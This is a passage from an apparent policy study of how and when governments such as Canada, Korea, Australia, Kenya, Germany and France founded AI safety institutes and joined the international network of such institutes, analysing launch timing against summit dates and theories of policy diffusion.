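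That same month Canada promised C$1 million through CIFAR to the British institute's research programme on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. CIFAR (2026) announced the selected projects in February 2026. Each received C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year, and they brought the programme's total to 16 projects. A month later CIFAR gave more than C$1 million to eight projects on the social side of AI safety (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).

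The institute's relations with AI developers are less clear. ISED's 2025 briefing note cites a memorandum of understanding with Cohere as an example of the institute's partnerships on safety research and testing. Elsewhere, the ministry says the government signed a memorandum with Cohere in August 2025 to explore the use of AI in public services. If these are the same agreement, safety testing was at most one part of it.

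The new government eventually doubled the institute's original C$50 million budget, adding another C$50 million in its national strategy of 4 June 2026, *AI for All*. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026) says the money is for tracking new risks, technical research and "transparency evaluations" of AI models, but does not say over how many years. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the Canadian institute and the three national AI institutes shared in more than C$200 million of new commitments. The strategy included another C$700 million to help smaller companies pay for computing power, so safety was still a small part of Canada's AI spending.

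By September 2026, as warnings about the dangers of AI caused alarm in many countries, the Canadian government was again treating safety as a priority. Carney signed an international call for control of the most advanced models, and Solomon discussed a "technology stability board" with other G7 ministers. The international board would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Pre-release testing was one of the questions Canada had left open when it launched its own institute.

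On 13 October Canada and Britain renewed the partnership they had announced on the eve of the Seoul summit. ISED's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) commits both governments to continued cooperation between their institutes, more work on common standards and more sharing of sensitive information through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. In May 2024 the two governments had said they would put measures in place for staff exchanges, which they were still "exploring" in October 2026.

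## Australia, Kenya, France, Germany and Italy: taking part, or staying out, without an institute

Countries could join the Network without an institute. Australia, Kenya and France had places at the San Francisco meeting in November 2024 as members, although none had an official national institute at the time. Germany and Italy, which also had no institute, had signed the Seoul statement but were not members.

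| Country | Signed the Seoul statement | Member in November 2024 | Nearest thing to an institute at the time | Later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Industry ministry, with the national science agency | Institute announced on 25 November 2025 |
| Kenya | No | Yes | Special envoy for technology | Institute proposed in a draft policy, July 2026 |
| France | Yes | Yes | Evaluation programme at two research bodies | National institute |
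| Germany | Yes | No | Federal cybersecurity agency | Institute decided on 8 June 2026 |
| Italy | Yes | No | None announced | None on record |

### Australia's first year in the Network

After the Seoul summit, Australia promised to join the network but not to create an institute. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) wrote that the country "will also join this network" and that it would itself coordinate the work of Australian AI organisations. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy website in the months after the summit, lists Australia, France, Germany and Italy as countries that had yet to announce a dedicated body.

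Australia's main public contribution in San Francisco was the yearly research money from its national science agency, CSIRO. The NIST fact sheet uses the phrase "is investing", which could refer to new money or to research already under way. It does not name the Australian delegates. The Australian Department of Industry listed one of its officials, Chelle Adamson, among the representatives at the Vancouver meeting the following July.

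Australia played more than a minor role despite having no institute. It led the work on synthetic content with Canada, and its industry department signed a memorandum on AI safety with the Canadian ministry, which the Canadian AI Safety Institute lists among its documents. The Australian contributors to the third joint test were CSIRO's data science arm, a university institute, the Gradient Institute and Mileva Security Labs. Australia's role roughly matched a suggestion CSIS made before the San Francisco meeting, that members such as Australia and Kenya might contribute in specialised ways while the more mature institutes took on greater responsibility.

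### How Australia chose its date

Industry minister Tim Ayres and assistant minister Andrew Charlton announced an Australian institute on 25 November 2025, a year and five days after the San Francisco meeting opened. Charlton told reporters that in 2024 the government had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute at the Seoul AI Summit" and was now delivering it (Ayres, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, 2025). Ayres made the same claim on the radio that week (*Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, 2025).

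The Seoul statement contains no such commitment, and the department did not mention one at the time. The ministers' version still shows that a government could come to regard the statement as a promise to found an institute. But Australia evidently did not think the promise was urgent, since it took 553 days to announce an institute. It kept its seat throughout that time.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources later released some of its internal briefings under freedom-of-information law, so the timing is better documented than for Canada or Korea. The department's *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) includes a submission, cleared the day before the announcement, in which officials noted that the date fell in Australia's AI Week. It also coincided with an AI event at the National Press Club held by the Australian Industry Group, a business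 association. The government planned to publish its National AI Plan a week later, with the institute as a key element.

Ayres gave a similar explanation in the radio interview. He had promised an AI plan by the end of the year and wanted to use that week to describe what the institute would do. The official announcement, Ayres and Charlton's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025), also refers to AI Week and the coming plan. It names the Network as a partner but mentions none of its meetings.

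The Network's members were nevertheless due to meet in San Diego on 4 and 5 December, nine days after the announcement. Officials said in the submission that the meeting would strengthen their efforts to make the institute known to partners abroad, but they did not give it as a reason for the date of the announcement.

The timing looks almost the same as that of Canada's launch just before the San Francisco meeting. The Australian papers point mainly to domestic events, and comparable Canadian papers might do so too. But the department blacked out part of the Australian passage about announcing the decision, and the missing text could have included a diplomatic reason.

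Australia announced its institute before it was ready to operate, so readiness does not explain the timing. That week, officials still had to create a project board, write a plan for setting up the institute and begin planning recruitment. They expected hiring and computer purchases to take several months, with a slowdown over the summer holidays, and hoped to begin in-house testing of the most advanced models by 30 April 2026. They reported that some functions already existed, including basic monitoring of risks and harms. The team that dealt with other countries on AI safety, which was the part of an institute that Australia most needed for the Network, was also in place.

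The government's mid-year budget update provided A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. (Ayres gave the first figure as A$29.9 million when he released the National AI Plan.) By February 2026 officials had designed the institute as a branch of the department with no statutory powers. Its four teams would handle emerging risks, technical evaluation, advice to agencies, and relations with regulators.

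In May 2026, Australia's ABC News (2026) reported that Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, had started as the first general manager of Australia's AI Safety Institute. A department spokesperson confirmed her appointment but said her team was still "working to establish" the institute. According to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute*, she would also keep leading the air force's work on responsible AI. The institute now has technical specialists and cooperation agreements with leading AI developers. Its website calls Australia a founding member of the Network, although the country joined more than a year before announcing the institute.

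### Kenya's envoy

Kenya is the clearest evidence that countries could join the network without signing the Seoul statement or announcing an institute, since it had done neither. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, represented the country in San Francisco, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. He spoke at a plenary session about making the benefits of innovation available to all nations, as Mabonga reported in *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*.

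Neither report names a Kenyan laboratory or technical agency. Kenya must have been represented by one of the "government mandated offices" described in the mission statement that ISED Canada published, and that office may have been the envoy's own. If so, the Network's members accepted a diplomatic office as equivalent to an institute.

CSIS noted that Kenya had become the final member instead of Germany and Italy, but like the American officials it gave no reason. The most likely explanation is Kenya's relations with the United States. In spring 2024 Raimondo and the Kenyan minister for the digital economy, Eliud Owalo, announced a partnership on AI, data and digital skills. Their *Joint Statement on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence*, from the U.S. Department of Commerce, mentions "potential engagement with the U.S. AI Safety Institute". The agreement came before the Seoul summit and also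 covered trade, as Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S., Kenya announce partnership on AI, digital data flows and trade* shows. Digital Policy Alert records that the United States and Kenya agreed to start a strategic dialogue on safe AI on 23 May, two days after other leaders signed the Seoul statement.

The hosts may also have wanted an African member. When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the ten members in September, it wrote that they all recognised the importance of sharing the benefits of AI "equitably around the globe", and a group with no developing countries would have fitted that aim poorly.

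The policy journal InterMEDIA describes Kenya's place in the Network as part of an effort to gain seats on the bodies that shape international AI norms. Thigo had already joined the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI in October 2023, as one of six Africans among its 39 members.

At home, Kenya moved more slowly. President William Ruto's cabinet set up a standing committee on AI on 30 June 2026, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The following month the government published its first national AI policy for public comment. The policy includes a Kenya AI Safety Institute that would check high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before widespread use, as Ogada (2026) reported in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans' data*. That role is closer to product approval than to the research and testing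 that most of the Network's institutes do.

The Kenyan institute was therefore still a proposal 22 months after the United States named the country as a member. Ogada's report gives no opening date or budget for it. Money may be a serious obstacle. Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI but who will call the shots* (2026) reports that the government's AI strategy would cost an estimated 152 billion shillings over five years and that the 2026/27 budget has no dedicated funding for it. It is also unclear how the institute would fit with a bill sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu, which would give oversight of AI to a new commissioner's office.

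### France's evaluation programme

France is a weaker counterexample because it had something close to an institute. In May 2024 Inria, the national research institute for digital science, and LNE, the national metrology laboratory, announced a joint programme to develop tests for general-purpose AI models. The Centre for Future Generations dated the programme to 1 July and included it in a detailed comparison with the British, American, Japanese, Singaporean and EU bodies. The Centre left out Canada and Korea because they had not yet announced enough about their plans.

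The programme was not officially France's AI safety institute, but it fitted the American invitation's description of an "equivalent" office. It was the obvious way for France to take part in San Francisco, although the American announcements do not name the body each member sent.

In the autumn of 2024, CSIS analysts thought France might announce an official institute at the Paris summit in February 2025, as Korea had done at its own summit in Seoul. They evidently thought this likelier than an announcement at the San Francisco meeting. France now has a national institute, INESIA. It wrote a paper on what evaluators should prioritise when time and computing power are limited, one of those that UK AISI presented with the Network's 2026 guidance.

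### Germany and Italy outside the Network

No official reason is on record for leaving Germany and Italy off the list of members. The lack of an institute can't have been enough to exclude them, since Australia and Kenya joined without one. Adan and colleagues observed that the EU AI Office could represent both countries, but that doesn't fully explain their absence, since France had its own seat alongside the EU's.

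France, unlike Germany and Italy, had a public evaluation programme and was hosting the next summit. This may be why it had a separate seat, but no government has confirmed this. It is also unknown whether Germany and Italy asked to join and the organisers refused, or they were content to leave the work to the EU.

Germany at least had an agency it could have sent, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which handles cybersecurity. The BSI had done this kind of work before Germany decided to found an institute, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up AI safety institute*, a story from the news agency dpa. The BSI would probably have qualified under the formula that admitted Australia's industry department.

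In July 2025 the German government answered questions from the AfD, an opposition party, about the risks of AI systems acting on their own. Its reply, *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Aufsicht* (2025), describes the network planned in Seoul as open to research programmes and supervisory authorities as well as institutes. It identifies the EU AI Office as the supervisor of general-purpose models and states that the government planned no further national rules for such models. The passage on Seoul does not explain why Germany had no seat.

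Eleven months later Germany decided to create an institute after all. The National Security Council, apparently concerned mainly about the cybersecurity challenges of advanced models, approved it on 8 June 2026, more than two years after the Seoul summit. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026), Pralle, Frei and colleagues describe the decision as carrying out Germany's commitment under the Seoul statement. The statement only praised such work, so their reading is generous, but it resembles the Australian ministers' account. In both countries, people came to see the statement as a reason to found an institute long after it could have affected a launch in 2024.

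Germany's institute began as a "virtual" one, made up of staff from the BSI and the Federal Network Agency, and was reportedly working by early August. The government formally announced the institute on 31 August and chose Berlin for its first phase, reportedly to keep it close to the ministries. Saarland and Bavaria had campaigned to host it, and the location of a later, larger version has not been decided.

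The government had not settled the institute's permanent legal form either. Pralle and colleagues favoured a state-owned company, which could pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants earn and carry money over into the next year. They warned that AI developers might hesitate to share confidential information with an institute run by two regulators, because one of them, the Federal Network Agency, enforces the EU's AI Act in Germany. Public budget proposals ranged from €60 million to at least €75 million a year.

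Germany apparently intends to join the Network. Pralle and colleagues infer this from its joint statements with Britain and France, but UK AISI still listed only the ten original members in July 2026. According to the dpa story, the BSI attended a December meeting in Seoul on AI safety standards. This is poor evidence that Germany had already begun to take part, because the Network's own December 2025 meeting was in San Diego, so dpa either meant a different event or got the city wrong.

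Italy is the least documented of the five. It was also missing from the July 2026 list, with no known explanation, and it has no known plan for a national institute.

### Governments with no institute to bring forward

A membership deadline remains unconvincing even with a looser condition. If an equivalent office had been enough, Canada and Korea would have had no reason to hurry, since their ministries and research bodies were at least as capable as Kenya's envoy or Australia's industry department. Kenya had not promised to build an institute, and Australia's department had not mentioned one after Seoul, so a promise does not seem to have been required either. A grace period after joining is no more convincing, because Kenya was still a member in July 2026 without having opened an institute.

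An attendance target is much harder to test with these countries, because a meeting can affect a launch date only if a government is already preparing an institute and has some choice about when to open it. In the autumn of 2024, Australia and Kenya had no announced institute to open early. Their inaction before the San Francisco meeting is therefore very weak evidence about governments that had already promised an institute and decided where to house it, as Canada and Korea had.

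A better comparison would be a government that had an almost finished institute in October 2024 but did not try to open it in time for the meeting. None of the five was in that position. France comes closest, but its evaluation programme was already running, and its own summit three months after the meeting was a more attractive occasion to announce a new title.

The later Australian and German decisions are somewhat more informative, because both governments were preparing institutes when a Network meeting was near. Australia seems to have chosen its date for domestic reasons. Germany made its decision shortly before the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul but waited until the end of August to announce it formally. Neither government obviously arranged its plans around the Network.

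Those meetings were probably less of an attraction than the one in San Francisco, though. By 2025 the Network had an established membership and met regularly, and Germany was not a member. The San Francisco meeting in November 2024 was the Network's first and was widely publicised, so a new institute would have been more noticeable there.

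## What the cases show when compared

Ten of the twelve governments compared here have named, announced or opened a national body for AI safety. Six did so within nine days of a summit or a Network meeting. For two of those six, the EU and Australia, the evidence points mainly to domestic reasons, so a launch close to a meeting may have had little to do with it.

The table covers the eleven signatories of the Seoul statement and Kenya, the only Network member that had not signed. Its last column shows the number of days between each launch or designation and the nearest summit or Network meeting.

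| Government | Pledge | Money | Designation or launch | Head | First work on record | Days from nearest meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Late October 2023 | April 2023, for the taskforce | 2 November 2023 | Chair kept from the taskforce | September 2023, as the taskforce | 0 (Bletchley) |
| United States | 1 November 2023 | 9 March 2024 | 7 February 2024, at the nearest | 7 February 2024 | May 2024 | 97 after Bletchley |
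| Japan | 21 December 2023 | Unclear | 14 February 2024 | 14 February 2024 | April 2024 | 97 before Seoul |
| Singapore | None found | 2022, for the existing centre | 22 May 2024 | No new head announced | Joint test, November 2024 | 0 (Seoul) |
| European Union | None found | Existing programme | 29 May 2024; in law from 21 February | 29 May 2024; safety unit, December 2025 | Joint test, July 2025 | 7 after Seoul |
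| France | None found | Unclear | 1 July 2024, evaluation programme | Unclear | Paper on evaluation, by July 2026 | 40 after Seoul |
| Canada | 7 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 12 November 2024 | No public date | February 2025, with partners | 8 before San Francisco |
| Korea | 21 May 2024 | No full budget published at opening | 27 November 2024 | 12 November 2024 | Model tests from January 2025 | 6 after San Francisco |
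| Australia | None before the launch | Mid-year budget update | 25 November 2025 | By May 2026 | None found | 9 before San Diego |
| Germany | 8 June 2026 | Proposals only | 31 August 2026 | None found | None found | 31 or more after Seoul, July 2026 |
| Italy | None found | None found | None | None | None | – |
| Kenya | Draft policy, July 2026 | None found | None | None | None | – |

Britain, Japan and the United States each launched their institutes less than 100 days after pledging them. Canada took 210 days from its budget to its launch, and Korea took 190 from its pledge to its opening. A government that starts in spring and needs about 200 days will finish in autumn even if no meeting is scheduled then.

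Canada made its pledge 44 days before Korea but launched its institute only 15 days earlier. The San Francisco meeting could have narrowed the gap, but so could a difference in pace between the two ministries. Two cases are too few to tell.

### The odds of a coincidence

The window from 12 to 29 November 2024 covers 18 days, from eight days before the San Francisco meeting to eight days after it. If each government was equally likely to launch on any of the 224 days from 22 May, when the Seoul summit ended, to 31 December, the chance of a single launch falling in that window would be 18/224, or 8%. The chance of two independent launches both falling in it would be about 0.6%.

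Neither government was likely to be ready in June, though. If they could have launched only in the 92 days from October to December, the figures rise to 20% for one launch and 3.8% for both.

The eight-day limit comes from the data. Canada launched eight days before the meeting, so anyone who draws the window after seeing that date can make it just wide enough. Someone choosing in advance might have counted two weeks or a month as close, which gives very different results:

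| Limit on each side of the meeting | One launch, from 22 May | Both, from 22 May | One launch, October to December | Both, October to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 8% | 0.6% | 20% | 3.8% |
| 14 days | 13% | 1.8% | 33% | 11% |
| 30 days | 28% | 7.7% | 67% | 45% |

The result also depends on which cases and meetings are counted. Canada and Korea attract attention because their dates are close together, but Singapore, the EU and France also designated or announced bodies between 22 May and the end of the year. Using all five dates instead of two raises the chance that at least two fall in the 18-day window to 5.5%, which makes the timing look less unusual. Counting days near the Seoul summit as well makes it look more unusual. Four of the five dates are within eight days of one meeting or the other, and the chance of that is about 0.1%, although starting the period on the day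 Singapore acted favours this result.

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the launches were independent. But both governments had signed the same statement, studied the same foreign institutes and knew about the same meeting. Both may also have wanted to finish before the end of the year. Any of these could have moved both dates towards November.

A low figure would only count against the idea that governments pick dates at random, which nobody believes. It would not be the probability that the meeting had no influence. Estimating that would require knowing how likely these dates were under each of the other explanations, including ordinary administrative delay.

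The calculation also counts a launch after the meeting the same as one before it. A government that wants an institute in time for a meeting should launch it beforehand, and only Canada did. The chance that at least one of two random launches falls in the eight days before the meeting is 7% over the longer period and 17% over the shorter one, which is not very remarkable.

### How policies spread between governments

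Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's decisions depend systematically on earlier decisions by others. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal symposium, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) studied the spread of privatisation, open capital markets and democracy. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that researchers try to disprove, was that each government decides independently. They described four ways in which governments might instead influence one another: coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

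Under coercion, a powerful country or organisation changes the incentives of a weaker one, for example by attaching conditions to a loan. To demonstrate coercion, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure, show that they wanted the policy and find the channel they used. The United States clearly wanted a network of institutes, but its invitation was also open to other government offices, so it put little pressure on anyone to found an institute. What happened is closer to a softer form that Simmons and colleagues also describe, in which a powerful country's choice becomes the standard that others coordinate on.

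Competition means adopting a policy because rivals for investment or exports have adopted it, so the policy should spread fastest among countries that compete in the same markets. The Centre for Future Generations saw "positive competitive dynamics" among the institutes, but it meant that each country wanted to shape international AI governance according to its own vision. Korea's ambition to represent the Asia-Pacific region fits that description. But this is competition for influence, and there is no sign that investors were choosing between countries based on their safety institutes.

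Learning and emulation are harder to tell apart, because both look like copying. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes them by what officials pay attention to. Officials who learn look at the policy and whether it worked, while officials who emulate look at the other government and want to resemble it. A child who avoids a hot stove after seeing someone get burned is learning, but one who jumps off a garage roof because an older brother did is emulating him.

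Shipan and Volden tested the distinction between learning and imitation on antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They measured the opportunity to learn by how widely other cities in the same state had adopted a law, and imitation by whether a city followed its nearest larger neighbour. They found evidence of both, as well as of economic competition and coercion by state governments. Imitation faded sooner than the other effects, and smaller cities were more likely to imitate.

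Canada and Korea could not have learned much from the results of earlier institutes. The British institute was about five months old when Canada made its pledge, and there was little evidence yet that such bodies made AI safer. Korean officials visited Britain, the United States and Japan to learn how to organise an institute, but by then their president had already promised one.

Emulation explains the pledges better. Simmons and colleagues describe research on countries that adopt international norms for symbolic reasons before they can put them into practice. Many governments, for example, ratified labour treaties that guaranteed welfare rights, but welfare spending then rose only in developed countries. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues were calling the safety institute an increasingly popular "institutional reference", or model for other governments. At the Montréal launch, Darpan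 Magazine reported, Champagne said that Canada was among the first countries to have one, a remark about its standing among its peers. According to The Logic, he also made the practical argument that an institute would build trust in AI, encourage its adoption and so raise productivity.

If imitation also fades quickly in international politics, it should explain the pledges of early 2024 better than the much later ones from Australia and Germany. But similar institutions alone do not prove diffusion. Gilardi (2016) stresses that diffusion is a process and not an outcome, so researchers need evidence that one government's choice affected another's.

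### Meetings and deadlines as spurs to action

Diffusion theory covers years or decades and cannot explain why a minister chose a particular week. Manulak's *Institutional Suboptimality in World Politics* deals with timing more directly. Governments concluded more than a third of the UN's global environmental treaties in two short bursts, in the early 1970s and the early 1990s. The second burst surrounded the 1992 Rio conference. Governments held it that year mainly because it was the twentieth anniversary of an earlier conference in Stockholm, not because of any new crisis.

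Manulak argues that reforming international institutions takes substantial resources and rarely succeeds unless many governments work on it at once. Each government therefore waits until it expects the others to act. A conspicuous date, or "temporal focal point", gives them all a reason to start, and officials plan backwards from it. The San Francisco meeting may have been such a focal point for the Network's mission statement and joint test, which needed several governments to act at the same time. The theory applies less directly to a national launch, which needs only one government.

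Druckman and Wallensteen (2021), in *Summit Meetings*, call the systematic study of summit diplomacy "remarkably scant". The closest parallel to an attendance target comes from the four nuclear security summits held between 2010 and 2016, where leaders discussed how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. The American hosts encouraged governments to bring "house gifts", or national commitments to specific improvements.

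*Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016) reports that before the first nuclear security summit, many projects were under way but lacked final approval, mostly for bureaucratic reasons. They included improving security at nuclear sites and removing weapons-usable material. The summit dates gave officials a reason to finish them. Gary Samore, who managed the summits in President Obama's first term, called them an "action forcing event" because leaders wanted achievements to display. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit* also reports that a major reason for having leaders meet was to influence national bureaucracies.

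*The Nuclear Security Summits* (Davenport, 2018) counts the house gifts and joint commitments by groups of states among the most tangible results of the process. But much of the evidence that the summits caused these improvements comes from their organisers, who had reason to think well of the format. Tobey was a senior official in the US nuclear security agency until 2009.

The Canadian launch resembles a house gift in some ways. The money was in place, most of the remaining decisions could wait, and Champagne needed only an occasion to announce the institute. But 38 heads of state or government attended the first nuclear summit, whereas San Francisco was mainly a meeting of technical experts. The contributions the Americans advertised in NIST's fact sheet were research funding and joint work, and they had not asked members to bring a new institute.

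Summits can also change what a government decides. The Strategist's *Fulfilling the promise of international summits* gives the example of G7 negotiations that helped a small group of officials, supported by Social Democrats and trade unions, win a modest change in economic policy. Hosting the Seoul summit may have helped supporters of a Korean institute in the same way, though no insider has said so publicly.

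There are much better data on deadlines. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) define a deadline as a target time combined with a penalty for missing it. They studied the US Food and Drug Administration, which had no time limits for reviewing new drugs until Congress passed a law in 1992. After that, approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and the drugs approved in those periods had more safety problems after reaching the market.

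Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) cites an earlier study of the same law, in which approval was 3.4 times as likely in the two months before the deadline as at any other time in the review, and 2.7 times as likely as in the two months after it. Other researchers have since questioned how robust those results are.

By this definition the San Francisco meeting was not a deadline, because no government faced a penalty for arriving without an institute. But a date can cause a rush even without a penalty. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that drug regulators in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea made 18.64% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for any other month, although no rule required this. Approvals also rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving and in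 Asia in the week before Lunar New Year, but neither holiday had this effect in the other region. Cohen and colleagues think officials wanted to finish pending work before a natural break.

A cluster of launches before a meeting would therefore not prove that governments feared losing their seats. The same research gives another reason to distrust the chance calculation, which assumes a launch is no more likely on a day in November than on one in August. If officials hurry to finish work before the year ends, launches will be more common late in the year whether or not there is a meeting. This may be especially true of Korea, where the head of the host organisation had wanted the institute to launch within 2024.

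### Five explanations and what they predict

The explanations overlap, but each implies a different pattern:

| Explanation | Expected pattern | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership deadline | Launches pile up before the meeting, and latecomers lose their seats | Members attend without an institute |
| Attendance target | Launches come shortly before the meeting, even with work unfinished | A government chooses to launch just after the meeting |
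| Budget and hiring cycles | Each launch soon follows the last missing piece, in different months in different countries | A launch with important pieces still missing |
| Imitation of peers | Pledges follow those of admired governments, but launches come in no particular week | A government plans an institute without a foreign model |
| Meeting date chosen to suit members | Launch dates are settled before the host picks a date | The meeting has a date before the launches do |

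The membership deadline does worst, since four members came to San Francisco without an open national institute and kept their seats.

The explanation that governments timed their launches for the San Francisco meeting fits Canada well but Korea only in part. Korea's October plan and the director's appointment suggest that the ministry was aiming for the meeting, but it then scheduled the institute's opening for the following week. The ministry may have settled for having a director in place by the meeting. That is plausible, but the explanation is hard to refute if it can account for launches both before and after the meeting. The October plan is therefore stronger evidence for it than the opening date.

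Governments had a reason to care about appearances. In September, GZERO Media's *National safety institutes assemble* reported that the San Francisco meeting would bring together experts from "each member country's AI safety institute", although several members had not opened one. But OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* had already listed Canada among the countries that had created an institute in June 2024, five months before the Canadian launch. Canadian delegates would probably not have seemed badly out of place at the meeting if Champagne had waited until December.

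Hiring explains the Korean opening better than the Canadian launch. Korea's institute opened 15 days after its director took office, about as soon as one would expect if his appointment was the last thing it needed. Canada's money had been available since June, and no change on the public record in early November made a launch newly possible. However, the ministry in Seoul may have hurried the director's appointment because of the meeting, so hiring is not entirely separate from the goal of attending it.

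Imitation explains the institutes' name and general design, and it probably influenced the decision to have one, but it doesn't explain why the launch date was 12 November.

### Which date came first

The United States may also have fitted the meeting around its members' plans. In that case the launches would explain the date of the meeting, and not the reverse. Public records from 2024 give this order:

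| Date | Source | Timing given |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | American plan for the Network | Meeting "later this year" |
| After the Seoul summit | Japanese trip report | Meeting in October |
| 27 June | President of the Korean host organisation | Institute within the year |
| 18 September | American announcement | Meeting on 20 and 21 November |
| 18–21 September | Canadian prime minister's office | Institute "in the coming months" |
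| 18 October | Korean science ministry | Institute in November |
| 11 November | Canadian notice to the press | Institute on 12 November |

The Canadian statement came from an event in Montréal in the same week as the American announcement. Trudeau discussed AI there with Yoshua Bengio, and Champagne promised in the accompanying release that the government would launch the institute "in the coming months". The release from the Prime Minister of Canada mentions coordination with international partners but neither the Network nor San Francisco. Canada had no public launch date when the Americans set theirs.

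The San Francisco meeting had a date before the Canadian and Korean launches did. The earliest public notice of Canada's launch date, the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne to announce the launch of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2024), came 54 days after the American announcement of the meeting. Korea's plan, as reported by The Asia Business Daily, came 30 days after that announcement.

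This order is what we would expect if countries timed their launches to attend the meeting, and it weakens the idea that the host waited for its members. It doesn't rule that out, because governments often agree on dates in private before publishing them. The October date in AISI Japan's trip report shows that delegations heard about plans before the public did. The Americans may have moved the meeting to help members that were not ready, or because of their election, but no public document supports either explanation.

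If the Americans did choose November to help the late starters, the choice worked only partly. By the meeting, Canada had not announced a director and Korea had not opened its institute. If the main aim had been to let both finish, the Americans could have waited until December or January.

### Decision, date and capacity

A meeting can influence whether a government creates an institute, when the launch happens, and how soon the institute can do useful work. It can have one of these effects without the others.

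The San Francisco meeting came too late to affect the Canadian and Korean decisions. Canada had already made its pledge when NIST published the American plan for a meeting, and Yoon made his the same day. The earlier summits are more likely to have influenced them. Bletchley and the first institutes gave Canada a model, and hosting the Seoul summit gave Korea a reason to make a pledge. In Australia and Germany, people later cited the Seoul statement as a commitment, which suggests a summit text can help to justify a decision long after the meeting.

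A meeting can influence an institute's launch date much more easily than the decision to create the institute, because a minister can move a press conference by a few weeks with little trouble. Both governments had already decided to create an institute by the time they learned the dates of the meeting, but they still had to choose a day for the ceremony, and Korea also had to choose a director.

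An institute's capacity depends on staff, computers and access to models, which a launch ceremony doesn't provide. The drug studies suggest that hurried decisions leave more work undone, and The Logic's report that Canada had not decided which risks to test for is consistent with that. But the consequences are less serious for an institute, because a government can settle a testing plan after the launch, whereas patients may take a drug before anyone corrects a mistake in its instructions.

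Meetings influenced when institutes published their work. The American strategy appeared on the first day of the Seoul summit, and Canada released its first joint test results at the Paris summit. Such joint exercises gave small institutes a task and a deadline. But there is no clear sign that launching near a meeting made an institute faster or slower. Korea's institute was testing models about two months after it opened, and Canada's published joint results after three. Japan's institute, which opened 97 days from the nearest summit, published its first work after about two months, though officials had started that work before the opening.
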